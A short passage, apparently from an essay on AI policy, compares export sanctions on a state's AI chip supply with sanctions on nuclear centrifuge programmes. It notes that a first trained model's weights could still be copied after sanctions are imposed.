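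Sanctions imposed after a state's first training run could still limit later ones. The state would have to keep using its existing chips while leading developers got better ones, and broken chips would be hard to replace. A centrifuge program under sanctions doesn't need to keep up with newer technology, because even old machines can eventually enrich enough uranium for a bomb. But the state would still have its first model, and could copy the weights to any computer able to run them.
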